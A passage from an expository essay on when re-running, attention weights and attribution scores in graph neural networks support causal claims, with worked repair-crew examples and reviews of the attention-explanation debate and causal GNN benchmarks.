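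This result requires the network's graph to be the true causal graph. The edges of a GNN often stand for something else, such as a cable or a road. Meng draws a separate causal diagram, but the edges in the graph the network computes on stand for coordination between platforms, mission routes and connections in the rock. *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (2024) proves that every GNN has a corresponding structural causal model on its graph, but the proof shows only that such a model exists. A GNN trained on the repair records would also have one and would still get the effect of crews wrong.

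### When a re-run does equal an intervention

Suppose the power company starts recording damage. The trained model now learns all four repair times, and its re-runs correctly show a saving of 4 days at a severely damaged station and 2 at a lightly damaged one. To get the average effect, we weight these by how common each type of damage is among all stations. The general rule is the adjustment formula:

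P(y | do(w)) = Σ_z P(y | w, z) P(z)

Here w is the choice, y is the outcome and z stands for the recorded confounders. With a crew at every station, the average outage is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 days, and with no crews it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 days. The misleading comparison used the same four repair times but weighted them 90 to 10 for stations with crews and 10 to 90 for the rest.

Zhao and Hastie noticed that users of machine learning often compute this formula already. To draw a partial dependence plot, they fix one input at a chosen value, run the model on every case in the data and average the outputs. This average re-run has exactly the form of the adjustment formula. It gives the effect of an intervention if the model predicts well and its other inputs meet Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts:

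1. None of the other inputs is an effect of the choice.
2. Together they block every "back-door" path between the choice and the outcome, meaning every path that enters the choice through an arrow pointing at it. A common cause such as damage creates a path of this kind.

Giving the model too much information is an easy way to break the first rule. If the company also recorded the damage remaining on the second day, a crew's early work would already have reduced that figure. A re-run that switched the crew off but kept the reduced figure would miss part of the crew's effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) includes a proof that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which leave out any effect the choice has through the other inputs. The strike model is open to the same error because one of its inputs is a damage score. If a user changes the weapon and the software doesn't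 recalculate that score, the re-run leaves out the main way a weapon causes delay.

Including every earlier variable in a model can violate the back-door criterion, because holding a variable fixed can create a correlation between its causes and so open a new back-door path. Two dice are independent, for example, but once we know that they add up to 7, we can work out either one from the other. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, the analyst must adjust for a common cause of the choice and the outcome, but doing so opens another path that requires a further adjustment. The analyst therefore needs a causal diagram to decide which variables to include.

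Zhao and Hastie also apply the method to real data on house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They train three types of model, and the plots suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. To interpret this causally, they have to assume that pollution does not cause any of the other inputs, such as crime or distance to the centre, and that those inputs block all the back-door paths. They describe such assumptions as subjective judgements and leave open whether the drop is causal or due to a confounder they missed.

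The adjustment formula also requires data on every combination that it averages over. If dispatchers sent crews to all severely damaged stations, no record would show how long severe damage lasts without a crew. The model would still output a number for that combination, but it would depend on how the network extrapolates. Even at the original 90%, only 5 stations in 100 are severely damaged and get no crew, yet the formula gives them half the weight in the no-crew average. A re-run of the strike model may likewise combine a target with a tactic that nobody simulated for it.

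In a network, the choice at one node must also not affect outcomes at others, unless the model accounts for it. Suppose the company moves a crew from a severely damaged station to a lightly damaged one. A re-run of the lightly damaged station correctly shows that its outage is 2 days shorter. But the outage at the other station is 4 days longer, so the move adds 2 days of outage in total. Repairs can also help other stations, for example by restoring power to one further down the line. A GNN can represent such spillovers through its messages, but only if the training data include enough different patterns of choices across the network. The re-run must also change every node that the real decision would change.

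### Randomised and simulated interventions

Randomisation removes confounding by making the choice independent of every confounder, so nobody has to list them. If the company tossed a coin to decide whether each station got a crew, half of the severely damaged stations and half of the lightly damaged ones would get one. The average outage would be 4 days with a crew and 7 without, and even a model with no data on damage would correctly estimate the saving at 3 days.

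The result applies to the population in which the coin was tossed. If 80% of stations have severe damage after the next storm, the average saving rises to 3.6 days, and if only 10% do, it falls to 2.2 days. The saving at each type of station is the same in both cases, but a model without data on damage cannot adjust the average for the new mix of stations. A different repair method or a shortage of parts would change the saving at each type of station.

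Simulations avoid confounding too, and they can do more than a trial. Bareinboim and colleagues note that someone who knows the mechanisms can find any causal quantity by simulating them. If the simulation involves chance, repeating a run with the same random numbers but a different choice gives a true counterfactual for that simulated case. A surrogate that learned only the average outcome for each set of inputs can't produce such counterfactuals.

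A blog post, *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025), argues that scientific models of mechanisms are causal under Pearl's definition. For example, a model of how a drug moves through the body predicts what will happen over time if someone raises the concentration in one part of it. That is a fair reason to use causal language about a simulator. But the prediction is true of the body only if the equations describe the body correctly. If the programmer assumed that crews save 3 days, the simulation will show them saving 3 days whether or not real crews do.

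### The strike paper's formula and the front-door formula

Meng recognises that seeing and setting differ. To deal with confounding, Meng calculates the effect through the damage:

Σ_r P(damage = r | do(weapon)) · P(delay | damage = r)

Meng calls this the total effect of the weapon on the delay. Strictly, it is a probability distribution for the delay under one weapon, and an effect would be the difference between two of these. The more serious problem is that the "do" appears only in the first factor. The exact rule is

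P(delay | do(weapon)) = Σ_r P(damage = r | do(weapon)) · P(delay | do(weapon), damage = r)

Meng replaces the last factor with an ordinary association between damage and delay. This is valid if the weapon affects the delay only through the damage score, and if no unrecorded factor influences both the delay and either the damage or the choice of weapon. Meng doesn't state either assumption.

Both are doubtful for a real facility. One of Meng's research questions is how delivery routes and timing affect a facility's resilience as well as the extent of the damage, and a damage score may not capture an effect on resilience. A well-funded programme might also have thicker protection and more spare equipment. It would then suffer less damage and recover faster from the same amount of damage, so the association between damage and delay would partly reflect funding.

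The formula does hold in a simulator if the experimenter chooses the weapon and the simulator calculates the delay from the damage score alone. In that case, the formula describes how the simulator works.

Pearl's front-door formula also calculates an effect through an intermediate variable m, but it allows an unrecorded confounder of the choice and the outcome:

P(y | do(w)) = Σ_m P(m | w) Σ_w′ P(y | w′, m) P(w′)

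The inner sum groups cases with the same m by choice w′, then weights each group by how common that choice is overall. Xia and colleagues list the front-door case among the effects that researchers can identify without the back-door formula. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, show that a single, more general formula arises both in the analysis of intermediate variables and in front-door models.

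A variation on the repair example shows how much the inner sum matters. Suppose crews help only by fitting a spare transformer. They fit one at 80% of the stations they visit, regardless of damage, and local staff fit one at 20% of the others. Severe damage takes 6 days to repair with a spare transformer and 10 without, and light damage takes 2 days with one and 4 without. Dispatchers send crews as before, and the company records the crews, transformers and outages but not the damage.

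| Method | Average outage with a crew | Average outage without a crew | Apparent effect of a crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 6.36 days | 4.16 days | adds 2.2 days |
| Meng's formula | 5.08 days | 5.44 days | saves 0.36 days |
| Front-door formula | 4.6 days | 6.4 days | saves 1.8 days |
| Truth | 4.6 days | 6.4 days | saves 1.8 days |

Meng's formula gives the right direction but only a fifth of the effect. Most stations with a new transformer had a crew, and therefore most had severe damage, so the transformers look much less useful than they are.

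The front-door formula works only if the whole effect passes through the transformer and damage influences which stations get one only by influencing where crews go. If crews were more likely to fit transformers at severely damaged stations, the formula would fail. It would probably fail for strikes too, because the depth of a target can affect the choice of weapon, the damage and the recovery.

### Claims about the model alone

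None of these conditions is necessary if the claim is only about the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the real features of an object from the numbers that someone enters into a program. The real features may have all sorts of causes, but the program computes its output only from the entered numbers. Changing one of those numbers is therefore an intervention on the program, and requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer. For the model trained on the repair records, "switching the crew input on adds 1.0 day to the prediction" is a correct causal statement about the model, but it is false if taken as a statement about crews.

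Janzing and colleagues use this distinction to choose between the two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared. Their example is a program that outputs its first input and ignores its second. In the data, both inputs are 1 half the time and both are 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The version that accounts for correlations gives each input 0.25 of the credit, even though the program ignores the second. The version that sets the inputs independently gives the first input all 0.5. They conclude that only the independent version is right for claims about the program. However, that version runs the program on combinations that never occur in the data, such as 1 and 0, so it may reflect behaviour that no real case would trigger.

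Even the correct version of Shapley values can be a poor guide to what a re-run would show. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, has both properties, as does the integrated gradients method.

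The theorem is about a user who sees the scores and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside that range and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave differently there, as neural networks are. The user then cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing, because for any score and any response within the range, some model produces both.

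Suppose two models use crew size to predict the number of days saved. The baseline is a crew of zero, and the user has a crew of ten. In the first model, the saving rises steadily from 0 to 5 days. In the second, it rises to 6 days at eight workers, then falls to 5 at ten because the workers get in each other's way. Crew size gets a score of +5 in both. Adding an eleventh worker increases the predicted saving in the first model, but reduces it in the second if the decline continues.

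The theorem covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as taking its gradient, sometimes did better on tables but were no better than guessing on images.

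They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it many times with the relevant inputs changed. For a choice with only two values, such as whether to send a crew, two runs give the complete answer for that case. So a re-run is better evidence about a model than an attribution score, even where it is poor evidence about the world.

The theorem does not apply to attention weights, because they sum to 1 at each node rather than to a change in the output, and so are not complete in the required sense. Experiments on trained networks would have to show whether they are any better as a guide to the model.

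## Experiments that change attention weights

An attention layer multiplies each neighbour's message by its weight and adds up the products, so the weight alone does not show how much a neighbour contributed. A neighbour with a weight of 0.8 and a message of 0.1 adds 0.08. One with a weight of 0.2 and a message of 3 adds 0.6, over seven times as much, but a diagram with line thickness proportional to weight would make its line a quarter as thick. Later layers may also discard part of what a neighbour adds.

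If every neighbour sends the same message, the attention weights make no difference to the result. They add up to 1, so the weighted sum equals that message whatever the weights are. Real messages are rarely identical, but they become more alike when each already contains information from the others.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with three parts: an encoder that turns each word into a list of numbers, an attention layer that weights the words, and a final layer that makes the prediction. Most of their encoders were BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions, so each word's numbers can contain information about all the other words. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital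 notes and answering questions about news articles.

Their first test compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sharply the output responds to a small change in the input, and the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the average τ between weights and gradients, with a range where the two classes differed.

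| Task | BiLSTM encoder | Encoder that handles each word separately |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The second test changed the attention weights and nothing else in the model. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same output (within 0.01 for classification). In one negative film review, the original weights highlight the word "waste" and the adversarial ones highlight "was", but the model's output is 0.01 with either set. Random shuffling changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

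They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Those predictions depend on a few telling words, and moving weight away from those words changed the predictions considerably.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth and that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower τ, although this should have affected the simple encoders too. They also acknowledged that the attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights by itself.

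Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the items that enter the attention layer, whatever the encoder did beforehand. Their models sorted Yahoo questions and online reviews into five or ten categories. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final layer.

Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in the models reported in most detail, which assign weights to whole sentences, the decision stayed the same after either removal in 84–90% of cases. This is partly because several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sport.

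Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, ordering the removals by gradient took fewer removals than ordering them by attention weight for over half of the texts. In models without an encoder, ordering by weight did about as well or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

In both studies, the weights were more informative when the encoder did not mix information across words. GNNs mix information across nodes by design, so in the three-node example, the factory's second-round weight on the substation applies to combined information from the substation and the plant.

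### What the reply rescued

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusion from the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for those weights separately for each text, whereas a trained attention layer computes its weights using the same parameters for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, so attention might provide one explanation without being the only one.

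They proposed four tests:

1. **Equal weights.** They retrained the models with all weights fixed at the same value. On a news task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does not need attention, they argued, shuffling its weights says nothing about attention in models that do.
2. **New random starts.** They trained each model eight times. For patients without diabetes the weights varied a lot between runs anyway, so large differences under an adversarial search are less surprising.
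3. **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions with different weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search.
4. **Weights as a guide.** They gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context, and measured how well it learned the task.

The F1 scores from the fourth test show what the weights are good for:

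| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model on every task, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four. So the original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for the task in general even if the model did not rely on it for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that adversarial models exist, and say this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful account of a prediction.

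The first test would be easy to apply to Meng's strike model. Someone could retrain it with plain averages in place of attention and see whether its error rises above 4.17 days. If the error didn't rise, the map of thick and thin lines would describe a part the model doesn't need for its accuracy.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled the question. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) noted that no definitive theory supported either side and that both relied mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that the formal case against attention was mistaken. However, they defended efficient attention, a processed version that isolates the effective part of the weights, rather than the raw weights.

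People who apply attention models have mostly adopted Wiegreffe and Pinter's weaker claim. A physics paper, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), describes a consensus that attention maps give an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats the weights as providing partial transparency, then checks them by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

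Research on language models has moved from reading attention weights to intervening on them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls raw weights insufficient evidence of causal importance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), however, describes the question as contested and notes that earlier experiments mostly used text classifiers. Its own experiments redistribute 16–24% of the attention in text-generating models to test whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

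Some recent models do pass tests of this kind. *CVTA* (2026) presents a model for irregular time series. Masking the three variables with the highest weights raised its mean squared error by 0.0417, while masking the three with the lowest weights had almost no effect. The second result nearly follows from the arithmetic, though. If three variables together hold 1% of the weight, removing them can hardly change a weighted average unless their messages are very large. Serrano and Smith's comparison with gradients is a harder test, because the gradient ranking could do better than the attention ranking.

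The results for graphs are also mixed. In *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026), removing the highest-weighted neighbour reduced the predicted probability on one dataset 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour, but the effect was weaker on another dataset. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested gradient-based edge scores for eight graph methods, and only a few consistently beat random removal.

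Attribution methods can be equally faithful and still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three of them to networks that plan vehicle routes. Removing the node that each method ranked highest changed the decision about equally often for all three, but the methods highlighted different kinds of information. Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between *an* explanation and *the* explanation therefore applies to more than attention.

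### One ranking for every node

Graph attention has a further problem that follows from the formula Veličković and colleagues chose. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, split the learned list a into two halves, a₁ for the receiving node i and a₂ for its neighbour j. The score becomes

e_ij = LeakyReLU( a₁ · M h_i + a₂ · M h_j )

When node i compares its neighbours, the first term is the same for all of them. LeakyReLU and softmax preserve order, so their ranking depends only on a₂ · M h_j, which does not involve i. If a hospital and a farm are both connected to a generator and a water pump, and the hospital gives the generator more weight than the pump, the farm must too. The receiving node can only change the size of the differences between its weights. Brody and colleagues call this static attention. A layer with eight heads can have eight rankings,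 but each applies to the whole graph.

Their remedy, GATv2, applies the nonlinear function before the list a:

e_ij = a · LeakyReLU( M [h_i ‖ h_j] )

This allows dynamic attention, in which each node can rank its neighbours differently. For example, if each state is a single number and M computes h_i − h_j and h_j − h_i, then a = (−1, −1) gives a score of −0.8 × |h_i − h_j|, which is highest for the neighbour most similar to the receiving node. A node at 2 then scores a neighbour at 1 above one at 9, and a node at 8 scores the one at 9 higher. The original formula cannot produce both rankings in one head.

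Brody and colleagues tested this with a lookup puzzle. Some nodes hold a letter and a number, others hold only a letter, and the network must give each letter-only node the number paired with its letter. The original graph attention network (GAT) could not fit its training data with one attention head. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 solved the puzzle with one head, even with 100 letters.

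On real data the difference was often small. On one citation dataset, single-head GATv2 reached 71.78% accuracy and the original network 71.59%. A network can therefore predict almost as well when its weights cannot represent which neighbour matters to which node, so its accuracy is not evidence that the weights represent this. A static ranking may be enough if the same few nodes are influential everywhere, and Veličković agreed that this might have been true of the datasets he designed the original network for.

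In a static layer, a thick line from A to B may mean only that A ranks highly for all its neighbours. If the strike model uses the original formula, the thick lines from one component to several others on Meng's map could all come from that component's single high score rather than from its relationship to each of them.

### Following an edge through the layers

Shin and colleagues argue that graph attention has an undeservedly poor reputation because of how weights are usually combined across layers. They start from the computation tree, which has the target node at its root. The root's children are the nodes that send it messages in the last layer (including itself), their children are the nodes that sent them messages in the layer before, and so on. The same edge can appear several times.

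Their method, GATT, multiplies each occurrence's weight by the weights on the rest of its path to the root, then adds up the results. In the two-layer example given earlier, this makes the edge's score 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, compared with a layer average of 0.575. In general, for an edge from j to k and a target t in a network with L layers, the score is

Σ_m [A_L A_(L−1) … A_(m+1)]_tk × [A_m]_kj

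Here A_m is the matrix of weights in layer m, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. The sum runs over all layers. For the last layer, the product in the first bracket is 1 if k is the target and 0 otherwise.

The average is even more misleading for distant edges. Suppose a two-layer attention model predicts the factory's output. The plant's message can reach the factory only by going to the substation in the first layer and on to the factory in the second. If the attention weights for those two steps are 0.665 and 0.4, the plant–substation edge scores their product, 0.266. The layer average also includes that edge's second-layer weight, even though a message sent along it in the second layer reaches the substation too late to be passed on.

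To test the scores, Shin and colleagues used seven real datasets, four of citations between papers and three of links between university web pages. They trained networks with two and three layers and picked 100 target nodes in each dataset. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the edge's attention score to zero before the softmax step, and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. (Deleting the edge altogether would raise problems of its own.)

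The table gives the range of results across the seven datasets and both depths. The last column is the probability that an edge that changes the prediction when weakened ranks above one that does not. A random ranking would give 0.5.

| Network | Edge score | Correlation with loss of confidence | Ranking of edges that change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GATT | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.87 to over 0.99 |
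| Original | Layer average | 0.05 to 0.37 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| GATv2 | GATT | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.64 to over 0.99 |
| GATv2 | Layer average | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.26 to 0.97 |

Random scores had correlations near zero. From these and other results, Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "indeed highly explainable" once the weights are processed properly.

This is good evidence that averaging is the wrong way to combine the weights. The broader conclusion holds much better for the original network than for GATv2, where GATT often picks out the few edges that change a prediction but gives little information about how much the others matter. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to the original network's static attention, which makes the weights behave more predictably. GATv2 can express more about relationships between nodes, but its weights are harder to interpret.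 More heads also weakened the results. On one citation dataset, the correlation for a three-layer original network fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight.

Part of the correlation may come from the design of the test. In the substation example, the scores before softmax were 2 for the plant, 1 for the factory and 0 for the substation itself. Setting the plant's score to zero cuts its weight from 0.665 to 0.21, but setting the substation's own score to zero changes nothing. The test therefore disturbs edges with high weights most, which favours any score based on weights. This bias can't explain why GATT beats the average, since it favours both.

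The shape of the tree may also account for some of GATT's success. Edges near the target occur more often in the tree, so adding up occurrences favours them even if the weights contain little information. On one two-layer network, adding up the weights without multiplying along the paths gave a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for GATT and 0.18 for the average. The comparisons with averaged and random scores do not separate the effect of the learned weights from that of the tree's shape. Applying the GATT formula with equal weights for all neighbours, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, would be a useful control.

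GATT also leaves out the size and content of the messages. It would still rank the neighbour with a weight of 0.8 and a message of 0.1 above the one with a weight of 0.2 and a message of 3. Because its scores are never negative, they can't show whether an edge raised or lowered a prediction.

Shin and colleagues also ran tests on artificial graphs for which the correct explanation is known. In one, the network predicts each node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. For the original network, GATT picked out the edges on that path almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on the same scale as the table's last column, while the average scored 0.88. In this test the faithful explanation was also the true one, because the designers wrote the rule and the network had learned it well.

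Real data come with no such guarantee. If a network were trained on the earlier repair records, a perfectly faithful score would show that it relied on the crew, but the network would still be wrong about what crews do. Likewise, in the citation datasets, the network infers a paper's subject from the papers it is linked to. Weakening one link may change the network's answer, but deleting that reference from the paper would not change the paper's subject.

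## Graph models trained to point out causes, checked against known answers

An attention network normally learns whatever weights help it predict the labels, so it may give a high weight to a neighbour that is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it. Some researchers have tried to correct this by adding terms to the training loss that favour causes. They usually call the resulting models causal.

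### Comparing learned weights with equal weights

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network*, measure how much a network's learned weights contribute to its prediction. They run an attention layer twice on the same data, once with the learned weights and once with the same weight for every neighbour, and subtract:

effect = Y(x, a) − Y(x, ã)

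Here x is the node data, a is the set of learned weights, and ã is the set of equal weights. During training, the program treats the difference itself as a prediction and compares it with the correct label.

Suppose a power station failed, and the network must classify it as "fails" or "survives". The layer gives these classes scores of 2.0 and 0.5 with the learned weights, and 1.2 and 1.0 with equal weights. The differences are 0.8 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21. The extra loss is −ln 0.79, or 0.24. If the learned weights gave the same scores as equal weights, both differences would be zero and the extra loss would be 0.69. Training therefore favours weights that move the prediction towards the right label.

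Swapping the weights is an intervention on the network, so "causal" is the correct word here for a claim about the model. But the calculation doesn't involve causes outside the computer. In a graph model of the repair records described earlier, the extra loss would reward attention to crews as a sign of long outages.

Wang and colleagues also tried tougher comparisons than equal weights, such as the network's own weights from an earlier training step. They say that estimating the correct causal effect isn't necessary if a stronger comparison improves the attention more. Their results support this. Supervision with equal weights, which follows their definition of the causal effect, gained almost nothing over an ordinary graph attention network, and their preferred version gained more. On a small set of university web pages (Texas), the ordinary network was right 55.2% of the time, the equal-weights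 version 55.8%, and the preferred version 58.2%. On a network of 169,343 papers, the figures were 70.96%, 70.96% and 71.20%.

The evaluations measured accuracy and resistance to noise, which don't show whether the weights became better explanations. A network that ignored the links reached 81.3% accuracy on the Texas pages.

### Splitting a graph into causal and trivial parts

Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, begin with a problem from chemistry. Certain nitrogen groups make a molecule mutagenic, but if most of the mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, a network may learn to look for rings. Their method, causal attention learning (CAL), tries to separate the two:

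1. A GNN reads the whole graph and computes a state for each node.
2. Small networks give every node and edge a "causal" score and a "trivial" score that sum to 1. The program uses the scores to make two copies of the graph, so an edge with a strength of 0.9 in the causal copy has 0.1 in the trivial one.
3. One loss term trains the network to predict the correct label from the causal copy.
4. Another trains it to give every class the same probability when it sees only the trivial copy.
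5. The last term combines the causal copy of one graph with the trivial copy of another, chosen at random, and trains the network to predict the first graph's label.

The last step adds together the lists of numbers that represent the two copies. Joining actual molecules could produce impossible chemical bonds.

Sui and colleagues derive the recombination from the adjustment formula, treating the causal part as the choice and the trivial part as the confounder. Rings taken from randomly chosen molecules no longer correlate with the label, so relying on them doesn't help the network predict it. However, the formula requires the true causal part, and the network has only its own estimate. Their causal diagram also uses the network's prediction as the outcome, not the molecule's real property.

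A claim about real molecules needs further assumptions. The causal part must determine the property by itself, and the data must contain that part. The training data must also include enough molecules with the nitrogen group but no ring, or with a ring but no nitrogen group. If the two always occurred together, the network could swap their roles with the same loss. If the real cause is missing from the data, as damage was from the repair records, the network can only put a substitute into the "causal" part.

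Sui and colleagues tested CAL on 8,000 artificial graphs. Each contains one of four shapes (a house, a cycle, a grid or a diamond) attached to either a tree or a random network, and the task is to name the shape. In the biased training data, 90% of houses were attached to a tree, but only 10% of the other shapes were. The test data had no such bias. GCN and GIN are graph networks without attention, and GAT is the original graph attention network.

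| Network | Accuracy after unbiased training, without and with CAL | Accuracy after biased training, without and with CAL |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.9%, 95.1% | 86.0%, 93.3% |
| GIN | 96.7%, 96.9% | 89.6%, 95.3% |
| GAT | 92.7%, 96.7% | 87.6%, 92.6% |

For GIN, nearly all of the improvement appears when the training data are biased, as expected if CAL removes a shortcut. For GAT, CAL added 4.9 points with the bias and 4.0 without it, so most of that gain probably comes from something else. On six real biological and social datasets, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.4 points, generally less than the variation between test runs.

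Better accuracy on unbiased test data is reasonable evidence that a network relies less on the shortcut. The evidence about CAL's explanations is weaker, because it consists of pictures in which the highest scores fall on the planted shapes.

### Causal claims in finance

*CausalGraphX* (Karanjai, Madhavarao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim for a model that uses graph attention to predict which banks will default when others fail. Its training includes an adversarial term to ensure that the network's internal states "capture causal drivers rather than spurious correlations". The model also generates counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest capital injection that would have saved Bank A in a given crisis.

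Karanjai and colleagues tested the model on large synthetic networks. They report that it predicted cascading defaults better than other models and gave explanations that were sparse, plausible and actionable. None of these qualities shows that the recommended injection would work. On a synthetic network, this can be checked directly by adding the capital to Bank A and running the simulation again to see whether the bank survives. Real records would be harder to use, because governments tend to put capital into banks that are already in trouble, much as dispatchers send crews to badly damaged stations.

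*Identifying Evidence Subgraphs for Financial Risk Detection* (2025) asks, "If company A goes bankrupt, will company B go bankrupt as a result?" Its method searches for edges and features that are enough to reproduce the network's prediction, and whose removal changes it. This can show which links the network uses, but not whether one bankruptcy would cause the other. A link may help the network's prediction simply because both companies sell to the same struggling customer.

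The training data in *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) come much closer to justifying the word "counterfactual". Each example pairs the outcome of a case as it happened with the outcome of the same case under different circumstances, both generated by a known structural causal model. When training and test data came from the same causal model, the network's mean squared error was 1.6 to 7 times lower than that of rival methods given the same pairs and the true causal graph.

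The network needs no causal graph as input, but this doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the pairs contain the causal knowledge. Only someone with a causal model or simulator can produce them. Meng's consistency loss also uses pairs, but without a label for the second outcome.

### Benchmarks with a planted motif

To check an explanation, researchers need graphs whose correct explanation they already know. They usually make these by planting a motif, a small pattern of nodes and edges that determines the label. In Sui and colleagues' artificial graphs, for instance, the correct explanation for the label "house" is the edges of the house-shaped motif. Researchers then measure how often a method ranks an edge in the motif above one outside it.

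In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to four kinds of model, using four datasets. One dataset, BA-2Motifs, is artificial, and the other three contain molecules with known explanations.

| Model | What its training adds to ordinary prediction | BA-2Motifs | 3MR | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
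| GAT | nothing | 99.3% | 97.3% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| CAL | causal and trivial parts | 98.6% | 96.3% | 77.6% | 96.4% |
| SMGNN | a penalty on the size of the explanation | 99.3% | 97.0% | 84.4% | 98.1% |
| GSAT | a limit on the information in the explanation | 99.3% | 98.4% | 90.7% | 99.0% |

CAL, the only one of the four trained to identify causes, matched the known explanations less well than plain attention on three of the four datasets. Only the gap on benzene is large compared with the variation between runs. Even so, causal training gave no general advantage on the task it seems best suited to.

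A high score on such a benchmark means the explanation agrees with the designer's rule, but the network may be using a different rule. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a cycle. A network can label them all correctly by detecting only cycles and classifying every graph without one as a house. An explanation that highlights the house would get a perfect score, even though the network doesn't detect houses.

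Low scores can also be misleading. If a graph contains two houses and the benchmark counts only one, a method that correctly shows the network using the other will score badly. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) calls this the "redundant evidence" pitfall and credits it to *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021). Their code includes three alternative benchmarks, one of which is an infection task like the one Shin and colleagues used. In *GraphFramEx* (2022), Amara, Ying and colleagues argue more broadly that evaluations often rely on a few inadequate artificial datasets, so their conclusions have limited scope.

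### Why motif tasks favour these models

SMGNN and GSAT are self-explainable GNNs, which output a subgraph as the explanation together with the prediction. Such a model has two parts. An extractor e picks a subgraph out of the input graph G, and a classifier g makes the prediction from that subgraph:

f(G) = g(e(G))

Because the classifier receives only the subgraph, this design seems to guarantee a faithful explanation. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested whether several models' explanations were faithful and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness.

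Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, show that the training favours what they call trivial explanations, the smallest subgraphs that get the same label as the whole graph. They prove that several popular training losses are lowest exactly when the model outputs trivial explanations, provided that the model predicts perfectly, its scores are all-or-nothing and its classifier would label any graph correctly.

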